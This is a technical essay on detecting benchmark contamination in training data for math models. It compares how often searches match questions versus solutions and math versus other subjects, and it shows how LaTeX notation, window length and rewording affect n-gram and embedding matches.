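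A text can also change from free to fixed, or from fixed to free. A forum reply is free text when its author posts it and becomes fixed once other people quote it. A contest problem becomes free text when a student describes it from memory after the exam. The argument therefore depends on how people copy a text, not on its subject. For example, a search is more likely to find a pasted paragraph about the French Revolution than a geometry problem retold from memory. If math questions are easier to find than questions in other subjects, it is probably because people paste them more often or because their wording is more distinctive.

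## Are math questions found more often than their solutions?

The best evidence on whether math questions are easier to match than their solutions comes from *LLEMMA* (2023). Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues searched the training data of Llemma, a pair of math models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, for the 5,000 test items in MATH and for the GSM8K test set. They searched for each item's question and reference solution separately, and counted a text as a hit if any run of 30 words from it occurred in a training document.

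The search covered two parts of the training data: OpenWebMath, with 15 billion tokens of web pages, and AlgebraicStack, with 11 billion tokens of mathematical code. It excluded the research papers, which made up another 29 billion tokens. Judging by the matches the paper prints, a "word" is anything between two spaces, so `\theta` and `&` each count as one.

| Benchmark and corpus | Questions with a hit | Documents | Reference solutions with a hit | Documents |
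|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH in OpenWebMath | 348 | 717 | 34 | 46 |
| MATH in AlgebraicStack | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GSM8K in OpenWebMath | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K in AlgebraicStack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In OpenWebMath, 7.0% of the MATH questions had a hit, compared with 0.7% of the solutions. The other three rows have too few hits for a comparison. Worked solutions are often longer than questions, so length alone would have made hits more common among solutions.

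### What the matching pages contained

The team then drew 100 of the question hits in OpenWebMath at random and read the pages.

| What the page contained | Pages |
|---|---|
| The question with no solution | 41 |
| A different solution with the same answer | 49 |
| A different solution with a missing or wrong answer | 9 |
| The reference solution | 1 |
| A different problem | 0 |

The 41 pages without a solution included lists of problems, discussions and hints. The 49 with the right answer included solutions by another method, solutions with missing details, and discussions that mentioned the answer along the way.

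So 59 of the pages had at least an attempt at a solution, and only one of these had the reference solution. People had kept the question's text but written their own solutions, as the argument from fixed wording predicts. The MathPile search also found only questions, but it couldn't show whether the solutions were missing or just worded differently. Here, many pages had no solution, and many others had one that was worded differently.

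One of the matching pages is a forum thread about a triangle whose sides lie on the x-axis, the line $x = k$ and the line $y = \frac{2}{3}x + 5$, and whose area is less than 20. The task is to sum the possible integer values of k. The person who replied linked to a graph, set the area equal to 20, found the end points −15.246 and 0.246 "using a little technology", and added the integers between them to get −120. The answer is correct, but a search for a textbook solution would be unlikely to match this reply.

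Solutions written by language models vary too. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, Google's math model. The researchers had the 62-billion-parameter version write 256 solutions to each MATH test problem. They compared the correct ones with the reference solution using BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 to 100. Only 160 of the 5,000 problems had a correct solution that scored 80 or more, and these solutions tended to be short. The model solved 84.5% of the problems at least once, so it came close to the reference text on about 4% of those.

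The same team had also searched Minerva's training data for questions and answers together. They took the 100 MATH problems on which the model's solutions agreed most often, since it was most likely to have memorised those. They scored each question-answer pair against 500-character stretches of the web data and read the 250 best matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 questions.

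This is compatible with the Llemma result. A search that compares the question and solution together gives a lower score to a page with the right question but a different solution, so such a page might not have reached the top 250. The problems on which a model's answers agree most are also probably easy, and only 39 of the 370 MATH items with a hit in the Llemma study came from the two easiest of the benchmark's five levels.

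### How much of the gap is due to wording?

Missing solutions explain part of the gap. If the 100 pages are typical, about 420 of the 717 documents with a matching question also contain some kind of solution. The search found text from a reference solution in only 46 documents. Most of the drop from 420 to 46 is probably because the solutions are worded differently. These figures are rough, since some of the 46 documents may not be among the 717.

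The recall of either search also can't be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many items had leaked. Azerbayev and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound, since the method misses items that are phrased differently.

Roughly 12 to 16 items had hits on both the question and the solution. The paper's accuracy figures, discussed below, cover 370 items with a hit on at least one of the two. Between 348 and 351 items had a question hit and 34 or 35 had a solution hit, depending on whether the few hits in AlgebraicStack were on items not already counted.

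Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. That share is an estimate of how much of the population they caught the first time. By the same method, the question search found an estimated 35% to 46% of the leaked items, and the solution search found an estimated 3% to 5%.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all hits are real, but neither is quite true. Copying a whole item produces both hits at once, which makes both estimates too high. False solution hits would make the estimate for questions too low.

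False alarms are a concern for the solution hits. None of the 100 question hits turned out to be a different problem, so the true false-alarm rate for 30-word question matches is probably below about 3%. The paper reports no such inspection of the 34 solution hits, and nearly all the 30-gram matches in the search of synthetic solutions described earlier were false.

Other searches of OpenWebMath support the same conclusion. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) checked 4,027 wireless communication problems against it, using 13-word runs, and found some overlap for 16 of them. The most frequent matches were textbook expressions, such as the great-circle distance formula, rather than steps from a particular solution. Azerbayev and colleagues also compared solutions generated by Llemma with OpenWebMath and got 13 hits, nearly all of them common sequences of numbers. In one case, the model wrote out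 the numbers from 1 to 100, which matched a list of reference numbers in an article on medicinal plants in Morocco.

If some of the 34 solution hits are false alarms too, the real gap is wider than ten to one. A shorter window would also produce false alarms for questions. With 20-word runs, the search matched two different problems that both begin by choosing a number from 1 to 100 at random, though one is about the chance that the number is a divisor of 50 and the other is about the chance that it is a perfect square.

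However, many questions are too short for the 30-word window. Anand's search, covered in the previous section, could take a 25-word run from only 219 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. If the full test set is similar, at most about 44% of its questions could have produced a hit in the Llemma study. Even difficult problems can be short. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) reports that 486 MATH problems at Level 5, the hardest level, average 40 words, but the shortest has only 2.

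Short questions may explain some of the 19 to 22 items for which only the solution had a hit. If someone copies a ten-word question with its long reference solution, this search can find only the solution. The others may be false alarms, or may come from pages where someone reworded the question and pasted the solution. The team drew the 100 pages it inspected from question hits, so they couldn't include any of these cases. Still, searching only for solutions would have missed about 335 of the 370 items, while searching only for questions would have missed about 20.

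### Did the matches raise the model's score?

Finding a question in the training data doesn't show that the model benefited from it. Azerbayev and colleagues compared the accuracy of the larger Llemma model on MATH items with and without a hit:

| Level | Items with a hit | Accuracy with a hit | Accuracy without a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 72.73% | 61.50% |
| 2 | 28 | 35.71% | 40.18% |
| 3 | 56 | 30.36% | 26.88% |
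| 4 | 94 | 14.89% | 16.61% |
| 5 | 181 | 6.08% | 6.39% |

The difference changes direction from level to level. Overall, the model solved 60 of the 370 items with a hit. If it had solved them at the same rates as the other items at each level, it would also have solved about 60. With so few items, chance could move the number solved by about 13 either way, so the comparison could miss an effect of three or four percentage points.

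One likely reason for the lack of an effect is that half of the inspected pages didn't contain the correct answer. Another is that the pages weren't repeated often in training. According to the mixture weights in the paper, the larger model was trained on slightly less than two passes through OpenWebMath. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment in which benchmark questions and their answers were inserted into training data between 4 and 144 times. Accuracy gains grew with repetition and faded as training continued on other text.

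But repetition can't be the whole explanation. The smaller Llemma model was trained on about seven passes through the web pages, and the team reports similar findings for it. On the triangle problem, it took the base to be k units long and answered 10, although the forum thread with the correct answer was in its training data.

Later results are mixed. *Olmo 3* found all of GSM8K in the data for the middle stage of training, but the model scored higher on GSM8K after it was removed. The paper cites another team's explanation that the leaked items were formatted differently from the test. Removing the leaked MATH problems lowered the MATH score substantially, but the benchmark's training problems were removed too, so the model may have lost useful practice as well as memorised answers.

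*Gaperon* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, scored 10.9 points higher on MMLU science and mathematics questions that occur in OLMo 2's training data than on those that don't. That comparison used another model's training data. Unlike the Llemma comparison, it also didn't separate the questions by difficulty, and questions that are widespread on the web may be easier.

The Llemma comparison on MATH would be hard to repeat today. Llemma's larger model solved 25% of the test problems, which left plenty of room for leaks to raise the score. *Olmo 3* reports 96% for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which leaves little.

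### Forum pages, copied datasets and model-written solutions

Later developers have searched much larger training sets but don't seem to have published separate counts for math questions and their reference solutions. *K2-Horizon*, for example, lists 5,218 matches with GSM8K in 966 documents and 1,619 matches with MATH-500 in 1,462 documents. Each match has a single score that combines the question and the answer.

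A combined score can miss pages that contain a benchmark question with a different solution, which were the most common kind in the Llemma sample. The *K2-Horizon* developers removed documents that scored at least 0.85 on the *Olmo 3* search tool, which by default gives the question 75% of the score. If they kept that setting and used the worked solution as the answer, a page with a perfect copy of a long question and a completely different solution would score about 0.75 and stay in the training data.

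The *K2-Horizon* counts suggest that the two benchmarks leaked in different ways. Documents that matched GSM8K contained more than five matches on average, as they would if someone had copied part of the dataset into a single document. Those that matched MATH-500 averaged only 1.1. The *Olmo 3* team found many documents made from benchmark files, with the original fields copied exactly and template text between them. Xu and colleagues found most flagged items alongside the answer in the benchmark's own format.

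When someone copies a dataset with its solutions, a search should find the questions and solutions about equally often, or the solutions slightly more often because they are longer. The ten-to-one gap in OpenWebMath comes from web pages where people discussed problems, so it may not apply to a corpus in which most leaks are copied datasets.

Training sets with model-written solutions are the opposite case. Developers collect problems from public sources and have a model write new solutions, so a benchmark question can appear in the training data word for word without its original solution. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compared only the user's side of each training example with the benchmark question and ignored the model's reply. This makes sense if the replies are new text, although it would miss a reference solution pasted into a reply to a different question.

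Searching for the questions finds leaks in these training sets. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports 91 hits among 58,674 distinct math problems from a collection that its makers had already cleaned. The hits include a word-for-word copy of a problem from the 2026 AIME, an American competition, and two paraphrases of MATH-500 problems. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) reports reviewed matches for 67 of the 500 MATH-500 questions in one training set and none in another. Some of the matching problems use different numbers, so not all are copies. Neither paper counts solutions separately, so the size of the gap between questions and solutions in such data is unknown. It should be larger than on forum pages, where people sometimes paste the official solution.

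Version A is therefore probably right for competition problems that people discuss on the web. The evidence comes mainly from one benchmark, one corpus and one long search window, but the gap is too large for missing solutions or chance to explain. Version A is probably also right for model-written solutions, and probably wrong for datasets copied whole.

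## Are math questions easier to match than text in other subjects?

Version B is the claim that math questions are easier to match than open-ended text in general. Testing it requires searching for items from several subjects in the same way. Xu and colleagues ran such a search on 24 benchmarks. They looked for each item's question or, in reading-comprehension benchmarks, its passage. They called an item dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character windows occurred in the corpus.

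### Contamination rates by subject

The table gives the percentage of dirty items in DCLM-baseline, which contains web pages up to 2022, and in six monthly web crawls from 2025. The figures from March onwards come from Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a web page where the team posts results for new crawls.

| Benchmark | DCLM | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
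| GSM8K (math) | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| MATH-500 (math) | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD (passages) | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |

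Someone who saw only the DCLM column might conclude that math is hard to match. The May column suggests the opposite, at least for GSM8K. But the questions and the search rule were the same in both months, so GSM8K's jump from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May must come from the pages that the crawler happened to collect. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 40% is 12 problems.)

A single source can change a rate this much. Xu and colleagues traced most of GSM8K's dirty items in the January crawl to one dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its makers added wrong steps and answers to GSM8K questions to test whether models can spot errors.

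The team also attributes the differences between subjects to how many copies exist. They note that benchmarks in long-established areas, such as reading comprehension, tend to be more contaminated, while those in newer areas, such as math and code, are still relatively clean.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a 13-gram search flagged 175 of 450 logic items (38.9%) but no math or commonsense items. The logic items matched because the test and part of the training data came from the same pool of problems, which the developers had assumed was reserved for testing. The result therefore doesn't show that logic puzzles are easier to match than math problems.

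### What the dirty items matched

Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items into four types:

| What the page contained | Pile | DCLM | Jan 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer in the benchmark's format | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, with the answer expressed differently | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
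| Unrelated text (a false alarm) | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%. The model was given only about 850 characters around each item's rarest matching window, so it would have missed an answer further down the page. The error-spotting dataset may explain much of the 30.2% in the January crawl. GSM8K accounted for either 55 or 76 of the roughly 670 dirty items (the paper gives both counts), and these could make up about a third of the items without a correct answer.

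The paper doesn't break these types down by subject. The low overall share of false alarms therefore needn't apply to math.

### Why the rates do not settle the question

The DCLM figures are compatible with very different combinations of prevalence and recall. Ignoring the few false alarms:

| Assumption | MATH-500 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds 90% of leaked items in both | 3.6% leaked | 44.6% leaked |
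| 45% of the items in both have leaked | the search finds 7% | the search finds 89% |

Math problems and prose passages are equally easy to match under the first assumption, but the passages are more than twelve times easier under the second. The rates alone aren't enough to determine which assumption is closer to the truth, so they neither prove nor refute version B.

However, a very high hit rate does put a lower limit on recall. Prevalence can't exceed 100%, so recall must be at least the hit rate multiplied by the precision. If 97% of GSM8K's dirty items in the May crawl were real leaks, as in January's overall figures, the search found at least 72% of the leaked items. GSM8K problems are therefore not inherently hard to match, and their near-zero rate in DCLM-baseline probably means that dataset contained few word-for-word copies.

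The contamination rate found for MATH-500 never exceeds 8.2% in these corpora, which does not give a useful lower bound on the true rate. Its problems contain far more formulas than GSM8K's. The search was case-sensitive and did not standardise notation, so it could miss a page with the same problem typeset differently.

### How much of the text survives

The same data offer a rough way to compare how well texts survive copying. If copies usually stay intact, most items with a substantial match should be dirty, not just suspicious (20% to 80% of windows found). These are the results for DCLM-baseline:

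| Benchmark | Items with at least 20% of windows found | Share of these with at least 80% found |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 345 | 99% |
| SQuAD (passages) | 410 | 98% |
| MMLU | 419 | 66% |
| CoQA (passages) | 280 | 33% |
| MATH-500 | 64 | 25% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 341 | 0% |

GSM8K had only nine items with a substantial match, too few for a percentage.

The low figure for MATH-500 has two likely explanations. The pages may contain real copies whose formulas differ, which would mean the search has trouble recognising leaked math problems. Or they may contain other problems with similar phrases, which would make partial matches poor evidence of a leak. Neither explanation would make math easier to check than school science.

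SQuAD shows that the wording of prose can be as fixed as that of a math problem. Its passages come from Wikipedia, which many other sites copy. When the search found a substantial part of a passage, it nearly always found almost all of it. These matches don't mean that SQuAD's questions had leaked, since they may only be with the source article, but that doesn't affect version B, which is about how easy a text is to match. The figure for CoQA, another reading-comprehension benchmark, is lower, so not all prose is like this.

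### A comparison with known copies

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, came closest to a controlled comparison. They made 200 pairs of questions for each of three MMLU subjects. In half the pairs, one question was a copy of the other, and the rest were random pairs. They checked whether a 10-gram search could tell the copies from the random pairs.

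They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of copies found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of copies missed. A perfect search scores 1, and a search that finds no copies scores 0.

| Copies | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.926 | 1.0 | 0.816 |
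| Reworded in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded in Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper doesn't give the counts behind these scores. If the search found all 100 unchanged copies in each subject, recall was perfect and there were 16 false alarms in algebra (200/216 = 0.926) and 45 in US history (200/245 = 0.816). Precision was then 100% in sociology, 86% in algebra and 69% in history.

Math ranked between the easiest and hardest subjects on this measure. But the copies in the first row were deliberately identical to the originals, so that row measures only how distinctive the wording is. It doesn't measure whether people are less likely to change a math question when they copy it, which is the main reason to believe version B.

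The zeros for reworded English questions are even weaker evidence about differences between subjects. The team had a language model reword each question, checked the result with a method such as n-gram overlap, and asked for another version if the check still found a match. If they used the same 10-gram rule for this check, the search was bound to score zero. The number of attempts needed in each subject would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

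A 10-gram search would miss translated copies of questions in any subject. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* showed that such copies occur in practice for MATH-500. The next section describes what happened when Yang and colleagues trained models on reworded GSM8K questions.

The experiment also covers only three subjects from one multiple-choice exam, and its abstract algebra questions about groups and rings are unlike competition problems. In a similar test on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the 10-gram search scored 1.0 on unchanged copies and 0 on reworded ones, so math had no advantage over code either.

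### Searching by meaning

Yang and colleagues also tried embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding search flags two questions if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Algebra questions tend to resemble one another, so at a threshold of 0.4 the search would flag many unrelated ones as copies. A threshold of 0.8 might work for algebra, but the search would then tend to miss reworded sociology questions.

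At a similarity cutoff of 0.5, the results for reworded English questions depended heavily on the subject. With a multilingual embedding model, the F1 score was 0.934 in algebra, 0.985 in sociology and 0.111 in US history. If the search raised as many false alarms as it did with unchanged copies, it found about 99 of the 100 reworded algebra questions, with 13 false alarms, but only 6 of the 100 history questions. A different embedding model found about 70 of the history questions and again about 99 of the algebra questions.

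This result favours math, but in an embedding search rather than an exact-match one. The similarity that helps copied algebra questions clear the threshold also helps unrelated ones clear it, which can produce false matches. Both embedding models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

*TinyGSM* (2023), a set of synthetic word problems, avoids embeddings for a related reason. In its developers' tests, embeddings mostly reflected a problem's topic rather than its structure. Two problems about buying apples may need different calculations, and a problem about apples may need the same calculation as a problem about trains.

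Some developers still use the same limits for every subject. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes a search for paraphrases that keeps pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such a range would be too strict for some subjects and too loose for others.

### False alarms in math

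Many false alarms come from the standard wording that different questions share. Yang and colleagues give an example of two algebra questions that each present a "Statement 1" and a "Statement 2", one about groups of order p² and the other about groups of order 42. Both questions have the same four options: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Including the option letters, this makes a run of 12 words, which is enough for a 10-gram search to report a match.

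If this frame caused all 16 false alarms in algebra, about 40% of the questions would have to use it, because the chance of two random questions both using it would then be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In a real corpus, any two questions with that frame would match.

False alarms also occur outside math, and US history had nearly three times as many. The paper doesn't explain them, but a likely cause is that many of MMLU's history questions open with the same instruction to refer to a quoted document.

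One remedy is to leave out the answer options, and another is to keep a list of harmless phrases. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a filter that tries not to remove text because of common 13-grams. These include the same row of true-and-false options and an answer key consisting only of letters. The *Olmo 3* tool, which the *K2-Horizon* developers also used, uses rarity weights for the same purpose, without a list.

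A longer window also helps. Anand found the stock ending "Express your answer as a common fraction" 1,225 times in DCLM-baseline, but it is only 40 characters long, so it can't fill one of Xu and colleagues' 50-character windows by itself.

A common sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 4 can match unrelated pages, as in the Llemma search. But an unusual large number can help identify a reworded question, because it may stay the same when all the text around it changes. Yang and colleagues found that large numbers often caused overlaps, so they varied the format of these numbers in their reworded questions.

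Ignoring the numbers can produce false matches. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of math problems in Bangla, compared 435 test candidates with 1,030 training problems and found no exact or near-exact copies. It then replaced all numbers and variables with placeholders to catch problems that differed only in those. This produced one match, but it was false. It paired a problem about the least common multiple with an almost identically worded problem about the greatest common divisor.

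It is sometimes unclear whether a match is a false alarm. *SoftMatcha 2* classifies the 36 items that only its looser search flagged as 7 false alarms, 18 reworded copies and 11 uses of the same template with different numbers. One MATH problem gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The training page had the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by a solution. Someone who counts only copies of the same problem would call this match a false alarm, but a model could still learn the method from the page.

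### How window length changes what a search finds

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared search rules on 13 benchmarks, two of them mathematical (GSM8K and MATH). They had no list of true leaks, so they judged each rule by whether the items it flagged seemed to help the model. Their method, ConTAM, subtracts the model's score on the unflagged items from its score on the whole benchmark. A positive difference suggests that the rule found leaks that raised the score. They applied ConTAM to four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models, whose training data they could search.

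They tried windows of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On nearly every benchmark, windows longer than 8 tokens missed items on which the models seemed to have an advantage. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, an 8-token window matched 67.9% of the items, but a 10-token window matched only 33.8%.

How a rule combines its matches mattered more for math than for most other subjects. The table compares two rules that both use 8-token windows. One measures the share of an item's windows that match anywhere in the corpus, and the other measures only the longest unbroken match. Each figure is the number of models, out of seven, that showed a statistically significant effect under that rule.

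| Benchmark | Share of windows | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 0 | 4 |
| MATH (math) | 0 | 3 |
| MMLU (exams) | 3 | 7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 5 | 7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0 | 4 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 7 | 7 |
| PIQA (commonsense) | 7 | 7 |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 7 | 7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6 | 7 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 2 | 1 |
| DM Contest, COPA and SIQA | 0 | 0 |

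The share-of-windows rule found an effect on 7 of the 11 other benchmarks but on neither math benchmark. Two other rules that also add up separate matches gave the same result. According to Singh and colleagues, math word problems often contain short phrases that match by chance, such as "a mosaic with chips of". A rule that adds up such matches can give a high score to a problem that never leaked. With the loosest settings, searches of Pythia's training data flagged up to about 90% of the items in some benchmarks, but Pythia showed no measurable benefit on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP.

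The longest-match rule ignores scattered phrases, but its best threshold still varied by benchmark. For the Llama models, it was 18% to 22% of the item for MATH, 10% to 12% for GSM8K and 8% to 9% for MMLU. Length may explain part of this difference, since the same run of tokens makes up a larger share of a shorter item.

The team also tried letting a match continue across up to five changed tokens. In the Llama data, this raised the average matched share by 4.8 percentage points for MATH, 3.1 for GSM8K and MMLU, and 0.9 for SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. The only benchmarks that gained more than MATH were two programming benchmarks. Small differences may break off matches with competition problems more often than matches with ordinary prose. The differences could be changes in notation in real copies, or different numbers in similar problems.

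ConTAM can't measure recall directly. A model may not benefit from a real leak, especially a weak model such as Pythia. A rule may also seem to work because the items it flags are easier.

Testing a model that didn't train on the leaked data can help show whether the overlapping problems are just easier. In *FineMath*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) searched for 13-token overlaps between their 1,584 Chinese word problems and Ape210K, a large training set, treating each Chinese character as one token. A model trained on Ape210K solved 71% of the overlapping problems and 37% of the others. GPT-4 solved 67% of the overlapping problems and 74% of the others, so the overlapping problems were probably not easier. This suggests that training on the matching text raised the first model's score.

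The overlap also varied within math and was much higher for basic geometry and proportions than for some of the other 15 types of problem. A comparison between math and another subject could therefore depend on which kinds of math it includes.

Short matching windows can produce many false alarms in math. Of the 11 million synthetic questions in *TinyGSM*, only 22 shared a 13-gram with the GSM8K test set, but about 38,000 shared an 8-gram. Most of the extra matches are probably stock phrases, though the developers don't report checking them. Someone who follows Singh and colleagues' advice to use 8 tokens therefore needs another way to remove false alarms, such as their longest-match rule.

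### Is version B right?

Nobody seems to have run the comparison needed to test version B. Precision would be fairly easy to measure. A researcher could take questions from several subjects, all written after the training corpus was complete, and search the corpus for them. Every match would be a false alarm, because the questions couldn't have leaked. *WirelessMathBench-XL* describes a check of this kind for wireless communication problems from recent papers, with the warning that related papers can share phrases. Recall would take more work to measure, because it requires copies that people made in the ordinary way.

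Math questions are probably easier to match than essays or chat replies, since people who write these aren't copying a common original. It is unproven that math questions are easier to match than exam questions in other subjects or quoted passages, and I don't have good reason to think it likely.

Exact-match searches have not shown math to be easier to match there. The scattered matches in word problems and partial matches in MATH-500 suggest that math may be somewhat harder to check.

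## How often does the same math problem appear in different words?

The text of a math problem can vary even when nobody rewords it, because the same formula can be typed in many ways. People who type mathematics for the web mostly use LaTeX, which usually offers several ways to print the same symbol. Schmitt-Koopmann, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *MathNet*, where they trained a program to read formulas from images. The commands `\ge` and `\geq` both print ≥, and `a_3`, `a_{3}` and `{a_{3}}` all print the same subscript. Writers can also put a subscript before or after a superscript, and add or leave out spaces. In a standard dataset of formulas from research papers, 174 of the 500 distinct tokens (34.8%) were redundant or made no difference to the formula's standard form. A third of all tokens were curly brackets, which are often optional.

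Some variants look different but mean the same thing. Jung, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) point out in *MathBridge*, a dataset for turning spoken formulas into LaTeX, that `\frac` and a plain slash both denote fractions, but scores based on n-grams treat them as different. Many researchers also define their own abbreviations for long commands, which Jung and colleagues had to replace with the standard commands.

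Programs that convert web pages to plain text also introduce errors. For example, if one drops the bar of a stacked fraction, one half becomes 12.

### Counting the matches for one problem

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented problem, whose answer is 5/6:

`Real numbers $x$ and $y$ satisfy $x \geq \frac{1}{2}$ and $y \geq \frac{1}{3}$. What is the smallest possible value of the sum $x + y$?`

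A web page has the same problem, typed by someone with other habits:

`Real numbers $x$ and $y$ satisfy $x\ge 1/2$ and $y\ge 1/3$. What is the smallest possible value of the sum $x+y$?`

The English is identical in both versions. A simple search lowercases both texts and deletes everything except letters, digits and spaces. The benchmark's version then has 24 words and the page's version has 21, because `$x \geq` becomes two words and `$x\ge` only one. The longest run they share is nine words, "what is the smallest possible value of the sum", so they have no 13-gram in common. That run contains two 8-grams, but any problem about a smallest sum could contain both.

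A better search standardises the notation first. It puts spaces around every symbol, replaces `\geq` with `\ge`, and rewrites `\frac{1}{2}` as `1 / 2`. Both versions then become the same 29 tokens. The table also includes a damaged page whose fractions have lost their bars (`x≥12 and y≥13`) and a cruder method that deletes all formulas.

| Page | Preparation of both texts | Shared 8-grams | Shared 13-grams |
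|---|---|---|---|
| Other notation | Symbols deleted | 2 of 17 | 0 of 12 |
| Other notation | Notation standardised | 22 of 22 | 17 of 17 |
| Damaged fractions | Notation standardised | 6 of 22 | 0 of 17 |
| Other notation | Formulas deleted | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

A 13-gram search can miss a word-for-word copy of a short problem just because the notation is written differently. Standardising the notation fixes this completely when the page is intact, but it can't restore a missing fraction bar.

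Deleting symbols also risks merging different expressions. It turns 1/2 into "12", and it turns both $x+y$ and $x-y$ into "xy" if the page has no spaces around the sign. The cleaning step in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* removes "irrelevant punctuation and symbols" before its 13-gram search. If that step works like the first row, the search would miss this copy. The copy would meet the second condition, a longest common subsequence ratio above 0.6, because the two texts share 16 words in the same order, which is 67% of the longer one. However, a sample has to meet both conditions.

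Deleting formulas can reveal a copy written in different notation, but it can also make different problems match. The 14 remaining words would be the same if the conditions were $x \geq 3$ and $y \geq 10$. *Let's Verify Step by Step* describes a search of OpenAI's math training data for MATH problems that stripped out the LaTeX before comparing n-grams. If this removed whole formulas, the search would have ignored differences in both notation and the numbers inside formulas. The team gave no strong guarantees that the search worked.

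### How far to loosen a formula search

Librarians faced the notation problem before developers of language models did. Sojka, Růžička and Novotný (2018), in *MIaS*, describe a search engine for mathematical libraries that loosens formulas in stages:

1. It converts each formula to a standard encoding.
2. It puts the terms of sums and products in alphabetical order, so that $b + a$ becomes $a + b$.
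3. It replaces variables with numbered placeholders, so that $a + b^a$ and $x + y^x$ become the same formula.
4. It replaces every number with one common placeholder, so that $3x^2 - 2x + 2$ matches $8x^2 - 3x + 6$.

The first three stages would help a contamination search. The third would match problems despite renamed variables, which can break every long run of matching text in a problem. The fourth finds problems of the same type with different numbers, and these may have different answers. The engine keeps the original formula next to the loosened ones so that exact matches still count for more.

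This approach takes a lot of computation because the engine also indexes every part of every formula. Indexing 158 million formulas from about 439,000 documents produced 2.9 billion entries and took 29 hours on eight processors. Training corpora are far larger than that collection, though a developer could run the method only on pages that already look suspicious.

### Reworded copies in real training data

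People also reword problems in the ordinary sense, as OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* warned. The team read their model's solutions and saw no clear signs of memorisation, but they couldn't rule out subtler forms. They moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training set and tested on the remaining 500, which became MATH-500. Many later teams check their data against it.

Yang and colleagues counted reworded copies of test items in several training sets. For each test item, they looked up the training items that seemed closest in meaning and used GPT-4 to judge whether each was the same problem.

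| Training set | Benchmark | Test items with a copy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training problems | MATH test problems | 79 of 5,000 | 1.6% |
| MathInstruct | MATH test problems | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |
| FLAN (reasoning part) | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |

One of the 79 pairs has this test problem:

> How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?

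The training problem is:

> How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?

The answer to both problems is 81. The longest run of words they share is "how many", so no n-gram search with a usable window could connect them. This can happen without a leak, because the benchmark's creators drew the training and test sets from the same kind of competitions, and developers routinely train on the training set, as intended.

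The 15.4% figure for MathInstruct, a collection of math training examples, is harder to interpret because it mixes verbatim and reworded copies, and the paper doesn't separate them. The paper calls all 769 "rephrased samples", but the four examples in its appendix repeat the MATH problem word for word and then add a request such as "Let's write a Python program to solve it." An ordinary n-gram search would easily find the longer ones. A whole-line search like MathPile's would miss them all if the request is on the same line as the problem.

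If a share r of the leaked items exist *only* in reworded form, exact-match search can find at most 1 − r of the leaked items. The evidence on r is limited and mixed. SoftMatcha 2's looser search found 18 reworded copies in addition to the 338 exact matches, which would put r at about 5% if all the matches are real. But the looser search accepts only similar wording, so it would probably miss the pair about multiples of 11. In the MATH training set, by contrast, r may be close to 100%, because people who split a benchmark in two normally avoid putting the same text in both parts.

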